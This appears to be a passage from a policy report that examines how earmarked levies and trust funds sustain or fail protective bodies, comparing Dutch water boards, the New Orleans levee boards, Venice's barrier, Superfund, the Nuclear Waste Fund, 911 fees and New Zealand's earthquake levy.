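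All primary defences must meet the standards by 1 January 2050. After ten years of the programme, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres that needed strengthening were up to standard, an average of 23 kilometres a year. Finishing the remaining 1,170 kilometres by the deadline would require about 49 a year, slightly more than double that pace. Some of the slow start was probably unavoidable, since the boards had to learn how to run these projects and a dike can take many years to plan. But the ministry reports that costs are rising faster than inflation and that projects sometimes reach their milestones late.

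More recent figures are somewhat better. The government's *antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, its answers to parliament about the fund that holds the national water budget, reports that the fund spent €320 million more in 2025 than in 2024. Spending was also €183.7 million above the forecast because there were fewer delays than officials expected. These sums also cover the fund's other water projects, so they do not show how much faster the dikes are being built.

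There may not be enough money to finish the work. The Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and freshwater supply, expected its measures from 2015 to 2050 to cost about €38 billion, plus or minus €4 billion, and its budget to be about €29 billion. The gap arose mainly because more dikes need work than planners had thought. The state and the boards have agreed extra funding for 2030 to 2036, and in 2030 they will decide whether they need more to meet the deadline.

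### Who has a say

The boards have an old motto, "interest, pay, say", meaning that those with an interest in the work pay for it and have a say in it. For centuries these were landowners, and those with more land generally had more influence. Town residents joined them much later, as the boards took on tasks that served everyone, such as sewage treatment.

Until 2023 a general board had up to 30 members, and seven to nine seats went to representatives of farmland, nature land and business. Interest groups chose these members, so other voters could not remove them. Defenders of the reserved seats usually argued that farmers' livelihoods depend on ditch water levels, that farmers pay large bills, and that they know the local water system better than most voters. Critics replied that farmers and businesses could already stand for election. With so many guaranteed seats, they needed only a few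 elected allies to control a board.

The critics were in effect alleging capture, which was most plausible in decisions about water levels. Farmers generally want low water in spring so that the soil can bear heavy machines, but low water also makes peat sink and give off carbon dioxide, can damage house foundations, and dries out nearby nature reserves. The farm gets the benefit while other people bear much of the damage. The reserved seats may well have tilted decisions about ditches and about who paid what, but there is much less reason to think they weakened the flood defences, because a flood ruins farmers as well as their neighbours.

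A government advisory committee recommended abolishing the reserved seats in 2020, and Laura Bromet, a member of parliament, introduced a bill to do so. Parliament settled on a compromise in which business lost its reserved seats from the March 2023 elections, while farmland and nature kept two each. Owners of land without buildings pay about 9.5 percent of the water system and road levies, so two seats out of 30 is roughly proportional to their payments. Owners of nature land also get two seats but pay only 0.2 percent. Those seats are hard to justify by "pay", so anyone defending them has to rely on "interest" alone.

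Farmers still had influence after the reform. BBB, a party that grew out of farmers' protests, won the most votes in the 2023 water board elections. But this time the influence came from voters, who can take it away in the 2027 elections.

Low turnout had long been the boards' weak point. In 2008, when people voted by post, fewer than a quarter of eligible voters took part. Since 2015 the boards have held their elections on the same day as the provincial ones, and turnout rose to about 44 percent that year and about 54 percent in 2023. Much of the increase must come from people who were at the polling station anyway, but higher turnout still makes it harder for a small organised group to win control of a board.

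### What outside reviewers found

In 2012 a new coalition government announced that it wanted to merge the water boards into a few large regions and remove them from the Constitution. The ministry and the boards' association then asked the OECD to examine whether Dutch water management was ready for the future. The OECD's report, *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (2014), was favourable enough that the minister told parliament there was no need to reorganise. Havekes and colleagues quote its description of the Dutch system as a "global reference".

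Some caution is in order because the boards' association had jointly commissioned the review, and Herman Havekes, the handbook's first author, was one of the Dutch officials whom the OECD thanked for their help. But the review also drew on more than 150 people from inside and outside government, as well as foreign reviewers, and it criticised its hosts. It called for tougher independent oversight of the boards, more ambition on water quality, closer links between water management and decisions about where to build, and better use of the principle that polluters and users pay.

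It also identified an "important awareness gap". People in the Netherlands took their protection from floods for granted and knew little about the risk or who managed it. This counts against the idea that a levy works because the payers can see what they are buying. Households kept paying for dikes they rarely thought about, which suggests that the legal obligation to pay sustained the funding more than public enthusiasm did. Low awareness also causes problems that a levy can't fix, such as people buying homes in deep polders without asking what would happen if the dike broke.

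The second six-yearly review of the Delta Programme (Deltaprogramma), published in September 2026, concluded that the Netherlands could not continue on its present course and needed to invest more in water management and change how it used land. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said technical fixes would not be enough and households should expect "wet feet and flooded cellars" more often. The programme's latest edition, Deltaprogramma (2026), still aims to give everyone behind the dikes basic protection by 2050. The criticism is mostly about where the Dutch build and farm and how much they will need to spend as the climate changes. The review did not find that the boards had let their dikes decay for lack of a levy.

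### Why the money has kept coming

The boards' most useful advantage is probably that they tax land and buildings, which cannot be moved. If an owner sells a field behind a dike, the buyer gets the next bill. A board can therefore raise its rates without losing its tax base, which reassures its lenders. A software company, by contrast, might move abroad to escape a levy.

The people who pay also benefit fairly directly from the work. Everyone in a district shares the same water system, so even a farmer who objects to the bill has fields that could flood. The benefit is local enough that a board can vary its charges to match it. Several boards, for example, give a 75 percent discount on land outside the dikes, which gets much less protection. Payment is less closely tied to benefit in the pooled contribution, since a family on high ground in Brabant gets little from a Frisian sea dike. The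 law has to require this contribution because local interest would not be enough to fund it.

Measurable standards make neglect harder to hide. An inspector can check whether a dike meets the legal standard for flood probability and publish the result, so a board that skips maintenance will eventually have a failing dike on record, even if no storm comes. The figure of 230 out of 1,400 kilometres could be calculated only because a standard defined an adequate dike. The standard does not provide funding, but parliament can use it to see how large the shortfall is.

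National backing matters for the large and rare expenses that ordinary levies cannot cover. Before 1953 the boards had payers who could not leave and faced an obvious local danger, but the dikes were still too low. The legal standards, the pool and the state's commitment to pay half of each project all came later. This is fairly strong evidence that a local levy is not enough by itself, though the national backing is also the part of the arrangement most exposed to national politics.

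Memories of disaster helped bring in these reforms, but they fade, and few people under 75 can remember the flood of 1953. In early 1995 the rivers rose so high that about 250,000 people had to leave their homes, and the government hurried through a programme of dike works that had been stalled for years. The water boards' tax bills go out every year around 1 March, even when people aren't thinking about floods.

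## Why do some boards drift from their task or neglect it?

The Orleans Levee Board in New Orleans had much of what has sustained the Dutch boards: a low-lying territory, a legal duty to protect it and its own property tax. The tax brought in more than $24 million in the year before Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. The board's staff stayed in an emergency centre outside the levees during the storm, and rescuers had to fetch them, mostly by boat.

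### How a levee board came to run an airport

Louisiana founded the Orleans Levee District in 1890 to keep floods out of New Orleans. The district's board began its first big side business in the early twentieth century, when it reclaimed part of Lake Pontchartrain, developed and sold the new land, and spent the proceeds on flood protection. A 1928 law then let the board run parks, beaches, marinas and airfields, according to a financial report by the Orleans Levee District. In an account of its work, the Orleans Levee Board (1972) cited its airport, marina and lakefront, as well as its levees, in arguing that the state should not merge it with other agencies.

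Later the board also leased dock space to a riverboat casino. *Levees* (2006), a chapter of the US Senate's inquiry into Katrina, puts the board's business income at $14 million in the year to June 2005. No other levee district in the state could run businesses like these. The Senate committee's staff read the board's minutes and found that members had spent more time discussing the businesses than the flood defences.

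A shortage of money is a poor explanation for why the board didn't move its emergency centre from the lakefront airport, which a hurricane had flooded in 1998. Its chief engineer told the committee that "there was never funding" for the move, but in June 2005 the board held $21 million in unallocated general funds and another $13 million that it could spend only on flood protection. In 2003 it had spent $2.4 million repairing an ornamental fountain near the lake.

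It is an even poorer one for the broken floodgate. A train had wrecked the gate in 2004, and the railroad had paid for repairs. The board's president, James Huey, called it an emergency in April 2005 and had the legal power to skip the usual contracting process, yet the gate was still broken when Katrina arrived. Huey could not tell the committee why. The board also knew that one levee was about three feet too low. It believed that the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal body that designs and builds such defences, should pay to raise it. On earlier projects the board had done the work itself and claimed the money back, but this time it only wrote to its members of Congress.

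Once a year, officials from the Corps and the state inspected the levees with the board, driving round at least 100 miles of defences in about four hours. Huey remembered pastries, news cameras and a nice lunch. The route left out the floodwalls along the 17th Street and London Avenue canals because cars could not reach them, and the committee thought the Corps had probably never inspected them after finishing them in the early 1990s. The board's grass-cutting crews probably saw these floodwalls most often, but they had no training in what to look for. A Corps manager nevertheless told the committee that the board had done "an outstanding job".

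Nobody had settled who would repair a major breach, either. The board expected the Corps to do it, and the Corps expected the board to respond first. Asked at a Senate hearing who had been responsible, the local Corps commander named the levee district and Huey named the Corps. The Corps did not take charge of closing the canal breaches until 1 September, three days after the storm.

### How much of the flood was the board's fault?

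Central New Orleans flooded when canal walls failed because of their design, which was mainly the Corps's responsibility. *Levee Failure Clarification*, a letter to the trade magazine ENR, cites the federal engineering inquiry's finding that the surge at the canals reached about 11 feet, below the roughly 12 feet the Corps had designed for.

*Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee Board* (Rogers et al., 2015) traced the error to a test of sheet piles, the steel sheets that anchor a floodwall in the ground. The Corps misread the results and decided that piles 17 feet deep were deep enough, when the walls needed piles 31 to 46 feet deep. The shorter piles saved about $100 million. During Katrina, water seeped under them and the walls slid. A federal court blamed the Corps in 2008 but could not make it pay, according to *The Spectacular Failure of the Outfall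 Canals in New Orleans during Katrina*, a page by the campaign group Levees.org.

The board may also share the blame for the canals. The Corps had wanted floodgates there, but the board defeated the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Levees Weakened as New Orleans Board Federal Engineers Feuded* (2011) reports that the board then won the right to hire its own consultants to design the stronger walls, with the Corps paying 70 percent of the cost. Neither side noticed the weakness. Rogers and colleagues reply that they found no sign of irresponsible conduct by the board on these two canals, and that the Corps itself had recommended raising the walls at 17th Street. One of them worked with Levees.org, which has long campaigned to put the blame on the Corps, but the court and the Corps's own 2006 report reached similar conclusions.

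The board's neglect left a gate open to the water and a levee too low, and it slowed the emergency response, but it did not cause the worst breaches. With three engineers on its staff, the board could hardly have rechecked the Corps's calculations, though it might have hired more engineers if it had been more interested in levees.

### The reform, and the fight over it

In 2006, Louisiana voters approved a constitutional amendment that merged the area's levee boards into two regional authorities, one for each bank of the Mississippi. The eastern one protects most of New Orleans. A committee drawn from universities, engineering societies and civic groups now nominates its members, many of whom must have relevant professional experience. The governor appoints members from the nominees, and the state senate confirms the appointments. The governor took temporary control of the airport, marinas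 and lakefront property, leaving the new boards with only flood protection, according to AviationPros' *With Demise of Orleans Levee Board, Owner of Lakefront Airport Unclear* (2007).

The new board made powerful enemies by pursuing its task. In July 2013 the eastern authority sued 97 oil, gas and pipeline companies. It argued that their canals had destroyed coastal wetlands that weaken storm surges, so the levees now faced larger surges and cost more to maintain. Governor Bobby Jindal said the board had overstepped its authority, and did not reappoint John Barry, the historian who had led the effort. In 2014 the legislature passed a law meant to end the suit. A federal judge dismissed it the next year on other grounds, mainly that the laws the board relied on gave it no claim against the companies, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. Whether the suit was mission drift depends on how one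 reads the board's mission, but unlike the fountain, the suit concerned storm surge.

The levees, which the federal government had rebuilt as part of a $15 billion system, held against Hurricane Ida in 2021. Three years later the legislature gave Governor Jeff Landry the power to choose the eastern board's president. Landry picked Roy Carubba, a civil engineer who joined the board and became its president within a few weeks. According to WWNO's *20 years after Katrina, politics creeping back into flood protection, raising concerns* (2025), four members then resigned, three of them complaining of a diminished "focus on flood protection", and more than 25 staff left, including four of the five people considered essential during a storm. In May 2025 the board could not gather enough members to approve its emergency plan before the hurricane season, and passed it some weeks late.

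In July, Landry replaced Carubba as president with Peter Vicari, a businessman who had attended one board meeting. Landry had appointed Vicari to the board that summer, passing over the chair of civil and environmental engineering at the University of New Orleans, whom the committee had also nominated.

The authority's spending has also shifted toward policing. Its police budget will be $13.6 million in the fiscal year that began in July 2026, up from $8.4 million two years earlier, according to *New Orleans levee police to see another spending boost in new budget* (Lubben, 2026). Policing will take up more than a fifth of the operating budget. When the board approved the budget, the engineering department had filled only 12 of its 18 posts.

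The authority's defence has some merit. It competes with private firms for engineers, and the police had vacancies too. The police chief says officers made 31,548 floodgate checks in 2025 and are the only staff out looking for faults at all hours. An officer on patrol would certainly have noticed a gate wrecked by a train. But the force also patrols the wealthy neighbourhoods on the lakefront, and Shane Guidry, the governor's unofficial adviser on the authority, counts preventing burglaries and car break-ins among its aims. A former board member worries that the authority will one day have to choose between a repair and new patrol cars. The 2026–27 budget includes about $1 million for patrol vehicles, half of all planned equipment purchases.

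### Venice: a barrier without a watchdog

Venice, which had no levy and no local board of payers, went wrong in a different way. Under a 1984 law, the Italian state gave the job of protecting the lagoon to a single group of construction companies, the Consorzio Venezia Nuova, without competing bids. The consortium studied the problem, designed the solution and built it. The Magistrato alle Acque, an old state office, was responsible for supervising the work but relied heavily on the consortium's expertise.

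In June 2014 police arrested 35 people. Prosecutors alleged that the consortium had used inflated invoices to pay for bribes and illegal political donations, and that two former heads of the supervising office had taken money from the consortium. The former regional governor, Giancarlo Galan, accepted a sentence of two years and ten months in a plea bargain. The government abolished the office and put outside administrators in charge of the consortium.

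The barrier works, however. It consists of 78 hinged gates on the seabed at the lagoon's three inlets. Before a very high tide, operators pump air into the gates to raise them. The gates were still unfinished in November 2019, when a tide of 187 centimetres flooded most of the city. Three years later, with the gates up, a tide of about 173 centimetres left most of it dry. The barrier entered service in October 2020. Its one notable failure since then came that December, when operators left the gates down because the forecast was too low.

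A construction company has good reason to want a flood barrier built, and to want it to be expensive, but less reason to care about the decades of upkeep unless somebody pays for those too. Each closure of Italy's flood barrier costs around €200,000, the gates need regular cleaning and repainting, and inspectors found corrosion in some of the hinges before the barrier had faced a flood. In 2020 Italy created a public authority to run the barrier, but it had no president until 2024. The money for closures and upkeep still comes from the national budget, so it depends on the yearly decisions that a dedicated levy is meant to avoid.

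### What studies of American special districts found

The New Orleans and Venice cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often such bodies fail. The United States has about 39,000 special districts, with functions ranging from libraries to mosquito control, and political scientists have compared them more systematically.

Christopher Berry's *Imperfect Union* (2009) looks at what happens when many of these districts tax the same residents. Suppose 10,000 households pay for a library district and 1,000 of them use it often. An extension would cost $100,000, or $10 a household, and would be worth $60 to each regular user and nothing to anyone else. The total benefit would be $40,000 less than the cost, but each regular user would gain $50 after paying their share. If 800 regular users and only 700 other households vote, the extension passes. Each district can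 do this separately, and nobody is responsible for the total bill. Berry compares this to fishing fleets that each take a little too much from the same sea.

Turnout in special district elections is often below 10 percent, which makes such results easier. Using census data on local governments in more than 3,000 counties, Berry found that places with more overlapping districts had higher total taxes, an effect of roughly 10 cents of every dollar of local revenue. Places that want more services may also create more districts, and statistical controls cannot entirely rule out that explanation. But in a separate comparison of libraries, Berry found that specialised districts spent more than city governments without providing a better service.

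Megan Mullin's *Governing the Tap* (2009) is more favourable to specialised boards. It compares the drinking-water policies of city governments and special districts, including whether they charged heavy users higher rates to encourage conservation. Specialised boards differed most from city governments where the water problem was mild. A city council that also handles schools, roads and crime tends to leave water rates alone until there is a shortage, while a water board has few other responsibilities. Once the shortage is serious, the council acts too, and the difference shrinks. A single percentage therefore can't describe the size of the effect, which varies with local conditions.

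The two books disagree about what a specialised board does when few people take notice. Berry expects it to serve the few who vote, at everyone else's expense. In Mullin's account, it may do work that a general government would neglect. Both can be right, because Berry mostly measured how much people paid and Mullin measured whether policy suited local conditions. A board could respond well to a mild drought and still charge too much. For flood defences or AI testing, paying 10 percent more for reliable protection would be fairly good value. But neither Berry nor Mullin measured how well boards maintain something that fails once in 40 years, and the Orleans board neglected its levees during the quiet periods when Mullin's findings would favour a specialised board.

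### Why a secure income is not enough

A board funded by a levy doesn't face a yearly budget vote, which is one of the few times anyone asks what the money is for. This does little harm if the public would notice poor work, as with rubbish collection. But until the water rises, a levee with a weak foundation looks the same as a sound one.

Other demands then fill the agenda. Marina tenants complain when a dock is broken, and a casino lease comes up for renewal on a fixed date. At the March 2026 budget meeting, lakefront residents told the board they had noticed more police patrols, but residents cannot see whether the piles are deep enough. This can happen without corruption, and some of the side work was useful and even profitable. The Dutch boards have equally secure incomes, but they have few other businesses to distract them and a legal standard that makes a weak dike visible on paper.

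Expert seats were meant to keep the Louisiana board's attention on the levees. They probably helped for some years, since members with relevant knowledge can ask better questions than a governor's friends. They also give no paying group a block of votes, unlike the seats Dutch boards reserved for landowners. But the governor could get around the experts without abolishing their seats, by choosing the president and declining to reappoint members. In 2025 Governor Jeff Landry's allies also tried to end the nominating committee's role. Lubben (2025) reported in *Gov. Jeff Landry sought to reshape New Orleans' flood protection agency* that the legislature refused. It did not change the governor's power to choose the president, however, and by March 2026 every member was a Landry appointee. Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 1240* (2026) would have made them all face a new senate confirmation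 vote, but the House returned it to the calendar in April without passing it.

Stephen Estopinal, an engineer who served on the eastern board for eight years, doubts that expert seats matter much. Even a board full of experts cannot tell the Corps what to do, according to *Past-Levee Authority Commissioner Stephen Estopinal on Recent Resignations*, another Levees.org page. This argument is fair for design, which was the main problem in 2005, but weaker for upkeep, because the authority's own staff have to close hundreds of gates before a storm.

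Outside inspection has the worst record of the remedies, largely because the inspectors weren't independent. The Corps was judging defences it had designed, and in Venice the supervisors depended on the company they supervised. Inspectors need to be independent of the builder, skilled enough to test what lies below the surface, and required to publish their results. Publishing measurements of every levee's height would at least have put the three-foot shortfall on record before Katrina.

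Limits on side business have lasted better. The levee authority has not gone back to running marinas or an airport. Its police force could grow because policing counts as part of the task. Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 56* (2026) includes the rule that reserves the levee taxes for flood protection and "all other purposes incidental thereto", a phrase that a determined board can use to justify many kinds of spending. The bill became law as Act 734 and took effect in August 2026. The police chief had also been the authority's chief compliance officer. The act confines the chief to law enforcement, with no say over budgets, staff or purchasing, but does not limit how much the board may spend on police.

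## Does money set aside in a trust fund reach its purpose?

Money in a government trust fund often reaches its purpose late, or only in part. The US fund for burying nuclear waste held $51.4 billion in September 2025 and had spent about $12 million of its own money in the previous year. But in New Zealand, a levy on home insurance has helped pay for the national earthquake-monitoring network since 2001, even though earthquakes emptied the fund it paid into.

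### How a federal trust fund works

A US federal trust fund gives much weaker protection than a private trust, whose trustee manages property for somebody else and cannot change its purpose. The White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, explains that the government owns the money in most federal trust funds and can change the law to collect less or use the money for something else. Until the law changes, the income may go only to the purposes in the statute. The name "trust fund" is often arbitrary, since some accounts called special funds work the same way.

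Suppose a levy raises 100 this year for an agency that does not need the money yet. The Treasury credits 100 to the fund, gives it government securities worth 100, and uses the cash for general government spending. The securities earn interest. They are an asset of the fund and a debt of the Treasury, so they cancel out for the government as a whole. They are also legal claims on the Treasury, much like the bonds it sells to investors, so critics who sometimes call them worthless go too far. But when the agency spends its 100, the government has to find another 100 by taxing, borrowing or cutting other spending.

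Most trust fund programmes can spend their money without a further vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. Social Security pays pensions this way. Several funds for long-term protection have needed one. Bearden (2015), in *Nuclear Waste Fund*, told a House subcommittee that Congress had to appropriate money from the nuclear waste and Superfund accounts before anyone could use it, and that these sums counted against that year's spending limits, however much the fund held.

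The fees cannot offset the later spending either. In Congressional Budget Office testimony, *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, Cawley (2015) explains that the budget already counts a fee as reducing the deficit in the year it arrives, so it cannot be counted again when the money is spent. For legislators dividing up the budget, spending a dollar from the fund is therefore no cheaper than spending any other dollar.

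The fees that support the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, avoid this problem. Congress appropriates a sum, a formula sets that year's fees in line with it, and the fees offset the appropriation. Because the money is collected and spent at about the same time, a large unspent balance is unlikely to build up.

### $51 billion and nowhere to put the waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 committed the US government to removing used fuel from nuclear power stations and burying it, starting no later than 31 January 1998. In return, power companies paid 0.1 cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold and passed the cost on to their customers. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year would have paid $10. The fee eventually raised about $750 million a year.

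Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site in 2002, and the Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, and Congress has not funded construction since. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces a House subcommittee's hearing notice and background, attributes the decision to abandon it to "policy not technical reasons". The law allows no other site, so the department could not use the money to build elsewhere.

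Nuclear companies and state utility regulators sued over the fee. The act required the energy secretary to work out every year whether the fee was too high or too low. The secretary replied that the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus. Judge Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, called this range "absolutely useless". The court ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero until the department did the assessment properly or Congress adopted another plan, and collection stopped in May 2014.

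The ruling protected the payers from an open-ended charge for a service that nobody was planning to provide. It did not reduce the cost of burying the waste, and the court accepted that future customers might have to pay for waste that today's customers are producing.

The fund has kept growing on interest. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* puts its balance at $51.4 billion on 30 September 2025. The fund gained about $1.9 billion during the year, nearly all of it interest and other investment income, and paid out $11.7 million, or roughly two days' worth of that income. Congress appropriated $12.04 million from the fund for each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the Department of Energy has requested the same amount for 2027.

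Meanwhile, taxpayers are paying for the delay. Power companies have sued the government for the cost of storing fuel that it promised to collect, and by September 2026 they had received $12.2 billion. The department estimates that it could owe up to $44 billion more. This money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account for claims against the government, and not from the waste fund. The Judgment Fund paid $1.1 billion in fiscal 2025, more than 90 times what the waste fund spent.

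The trust fund did not cause the dispute over Yucca Mountain, since Nevada would presumably have objected just as strongly to a repository funded by income tax. But the fund's large balance did little to force a decision. If anything, the unspent fees were convenient for the federal government. Cawley calculates that by 2015 fees had exceeded spending from the fund by $14 billion, which reduced federal deficits by the same amount.

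Inflation also eroded the fee's value. The department left it at 0.1 cent for 31 years while US consumer prices more than doubled. Decades of interest partly made up for this, but a monitoring body that spent its levy every year would have lost more than half its purchasing power without any vote to cut its funding.

In January 2026 the department invited states to host "innovation campuses" that would handle nuclear fuel from enrichment to disposal, and by September it had signed preliminary agreements with six states. The fee could return if one of these agreements leads to a legally adequate disposal plan.

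### What happened when the Superfund taxes lapsed

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up the country's worst toxic sites. Companies that caused the pollution are supposed to pay, and the trust fund covers sites where no responsible company can pay. Congress funded it with taxes on crude oil and 42 basic chemicals, later added a tax on corporate income, and let all of them expire at the end of 1995.

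The balance kept the programme going for several years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) says the tax money had run out by the end of fiscal 2003. After that, general taxpayers paid for most of the programme, which was getting roughly $1.2 billion a year before the taxes returned. Dozens of sites were ready for construction work but lacked the money to start. Mathy Stanislaus, who ran the waste office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Obama, told Bogardus and Borst (2024), in *Superfund tax shortfall*, that there had been "tremendous backlogs throughout the country".

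The EPA (2025) reports that it cleared a backlog of 49 unfunded sites in fiscal 2022. The new taxes had hardly begun by then. The agency paid for the work with part of a one-off $3.5 billion that Congress had transferred from general revenue, the same source that had funded the program while the backlog built up.

The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double its 1995 rates, which roughly made up for inflation since then. The oil tax followed in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted yearly for inflation. At first, the taxes raised far less than the Treasury had forecast.

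| Fiscal year when the money became available | Earlier forecast | Received | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.55 billion | $1.20 billion | 47% |
| 2025 | $2.17 billion | $1.46 billion | 67% |
| 2026 | $1.59 billion | $1.61 billion | 101% |

The chemical tax caused most of the first shortfall, raising $473 million against a forecast of almost $1.7 billion. Importers have to work out how much of each taxed chemical went into a product, and trade groups said their members were struggling with unfinished tax rules. Later forecasts were much more accurate, mainly because they were lower. According to the EPA (2026), the forecast for 2027 is now $1.71 billion.

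Congress lets the EPA spend each year's tax receipts without a further appropriation, but only in the following year, once the Treasury has certified how much came in. This precaution keeps the agency from committing money that may never arrive. But when legislators cut the EPA's budget for 2024, they relied on the original forecasts without waiting for the certified figure.

Lawsuits and engineering work, which can take years, also held up clean-ups. Susan Bodine, who headed the waste office under George W. Bush, pointed out in 2024 that the programme was holding more money than it spent. On 1 October 2025 it still had $1.21 billion of earlier tax receipts not committed to any project, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*. The chemical tax will expire again at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it, but the oil tax is permanent, so some tax revenue would continue.

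### Emergency-call fees that pay for other things

Telephone customers in most of the United States pay a small fee to support 911, the emergency number. State and local governments collect it, and some spend part of it on other things. The FCC (2024), the federal communications regulator, found that Nevada, New Jersey and New York diverted $215.7 million in 2023, about 5.35 percent of all 911 fees that states and territories collected.

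All three used some of the money for public safety programmes unrelated to 911. New Jersey and New York also used some for unspecified purposes or purposes unrelated to public safety. The loss was only 5 percent nationally, but it all fell on these three states. It is also large compared with the cost of modernising the system. *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go*, a page by NGA911, which sells emergency-call technology, cites a later FCC report that put nationwide spending on next-generation 911 systems at about $535 million in 2024.

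Diversion has become less common. The Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Annual Report on State 911 Fees* (2018) says six states and one territory diverted almost $285 million in 2017, or 9.7 percent of the fees collected. A year later the FCC found that five states had diverted more than 7 percent. Congress requires the regulator to name those that divert fees every year, and diversion can cost a state some federal grants. This pressure may have helped, since Montana, Rhode Island and West Virginia are no longer on the list. But Nevada, New Jersey and New York were on it in all three of these reports, so being named evidently does not deter a determined legislature.

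The reports also measure only the most visible kind of diversion. If a state spends the entire fee on 911 but cuts the general tax funding it used to provide for the service, the reports do not count this as diversion.

### New Zealand's empty fund and working seismometers

New Zealand has run a public insurance scheme for earthquake damage since 1945. Homeowners who buy private fire insurance pay a levy along with the premium, and the insurer passes it on to a public body, long known as the Earthquake Commission. The commission pays for damage to a home up to a cap, and private insurers cover the rest. Until 2012 the levy was 5 cents for every NZ$100 of cover, or at most NZ$60 a year for a house and its contents, before tax.

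By 2010 the commission had saved about NZ$6 billion in its Natural Disaster Fund. It had also bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and the government was required by law to cover whatever the commission could not pay. Then a series of earthquakes struck Canterbury, including one in February 2011 that killed 185 people in and around Christchurch. The commission received more than 450,000 claims, which cost it over NZ$10 billion and used up nearly all of the fund. The Kaikōura earthquake of 2016 took much of what was left.

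The government tripled the levy to 15 cents in 2012 and raised it to 20 cents in 2017. In 2022 it doubled the maximum cover for a building to NZ$300,000 and cut the rate to 16 cents, so the most a homeowner could pay became NZ$480 a year before tax, eight times the old maximum of NZ$60. The old levy had clearly been low for the risk, though that doesn't settle how large a fund should be. A new law renamed the commission the Natural Hazards Commission in July 2024.

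A fund that a disaster uses up has served its purpose, at least if somebody covers the remaining costs. But the commission handled the claims less well. It had about 20 permanent staff when the earthquakes began, and a public inquiry in 2020 found it badly unprepared for the number of claims. Some homeowners waited years for repairs or needed them redone. The money was available, but the commission had not spent enough of it on the people and systems it would need.

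The commission did better with monitoring. In 2001 it began funding GeoNet, a national network of seismometers, satellite positioning stations, volcano cameras and tsunami gauges. GNS Science, a government research institute, built and ran the network, and the commission paid around NZ$5 million a year at first. GeoNet publishes its data for free. Scientists used the data to forecast aftershocks in Canterbury, and engineers use them to learn how the ground shakes under buildings.

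The commission had its own reasons to pay for GeoNet. It insured homes against the hazards that GeoNet measures, and good data helped it estimate losses and negotiate with reinsurers. Research was also one of its legal functions, so monitoring was part of its job.

The arrangement probably survived the Canterbury earthquakes because of the government's guarantee. Claims came to NZ$10 billion, enough to fund GeoNet at its original cost for 2,000 years. Without the guarantee, it would have been very tempting to cut GeoNet's funding to pay a few more homeowners. The commission also kept receiving levy income, so it could pay for monitoring without needing a balance in the fund.

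The levy has never been GeoNet's only funding, as other government bodies also contribute. The levy kept the instruments running through the quiet years between disasters, but staff began watching them around the clock only after the Kaikōura earthquake, when extra government money paid for a monitoring centre that opened in 2018.

### When new money replaces old

Substitution can undo much of a levy's effect even when all the money goes to the right purpose. Suppose a monitoring agency gets 80 a year from general taxes. A new levy brings in 100, and the legislature responds by cutting the general money to 20. The agency now has 120, only 40 more than before, even though an auditor could trace the whole levy to the agency's work. The other 60 has in effect gone to whatever the legislature did with the general money it saved.

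Superfund came close to this example. The EPA says the revived taxes were meant to add to its yearly appropriation, but Congress then cut the appropriation by $744.5 million for 2024, to $538 million. With $1.2 billion of tax money available, the programme had about $460 million more than before, or 38 cents for every dollar of tax. The effect on that year's work was even smaller, because the agency put $696 million of the tax money into its 2024 plan, less than the cut, and used much of it to bring its main programmes back to their 2023 levels.

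The White House budget for 2027 would go further, combining $290 million of appropriations with $1.7 billion of taxes. Without adjusting for inflation, the programme would have about $700 million more than before the cut, a gain of 42 cents for each dollar of tax. Making the money easy to spend solved the problem that has frozen the Nuclear Waste Fund, but it also gave Congress a convenient reason to reduce its own contribution.

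Some supporters would not call this a failure. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman who had fought for the taxes, said they should supplement the programme and not uphold it, but he also praised them for saving Americans $1.2 billion in a single year. Replacing general tax money with levy money achieves the aim of making polluters pay instead of taxpayers. It is a failure only if the aim is to clean up more sites, and laws that create levies often don't make clear which aim they are meant to serve.

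Dye and McGuire (1992), in *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues on the Level and Composition of Expenditures*, compared the budgets of American states that earmarked different amounts for purposes such as roads and schools. An extra earmarked dollar generally went with much less than a dollar of extra spending on its purpose, and in some categories with no clear increase. It is hard to tell from such comparisons how much spending earmarking causes, because states choose their earmarks. A state whose voters care about schools may earmark money for them and would have spent more on them anyway.

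Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed states over time as they introduced lotteries, some of which earmarked their profits for schools. After allowing for existing trends in school spending, they found that a dollar of earmarked profit raised school spending by roughly 50 to 70 cents, so states took back a good part of the money. The increase was still larger than that from a dollar of lottery profit without an earmark.

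Schools are an imperfect guide to small protective bodies. Parents and teachers notice when a state cuts school funding, which should limit substitution, whereas few people would notice a cut to a seismometer network. But a legislature can only withdraw money it already provides. If a body gets 10 from general taxes and a levy brings in 100, its budget still rises by at least 90. Substitution is therefore a much greater danger for an established programme than for a new one, although a new body may lose general funding it would otherwise have received later.

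Some laws try to prevent substitution by requiring the government to keep up its previous contribution. This works for a few years, until inflation erodes the value of the required sum and the task grows.

### Would yearly budgets have provided more?

Defenders of earmarks say it is unfair to judge a levy by how much of it reaches its purpose, because the purpose would not have been fully funded without the levy either. Lisa Frank of the campaign group Environment America made this argument about Superfund in 2024. The taxes had raised less than half of what was forecast, but the programme was still getting more money than it had in years.

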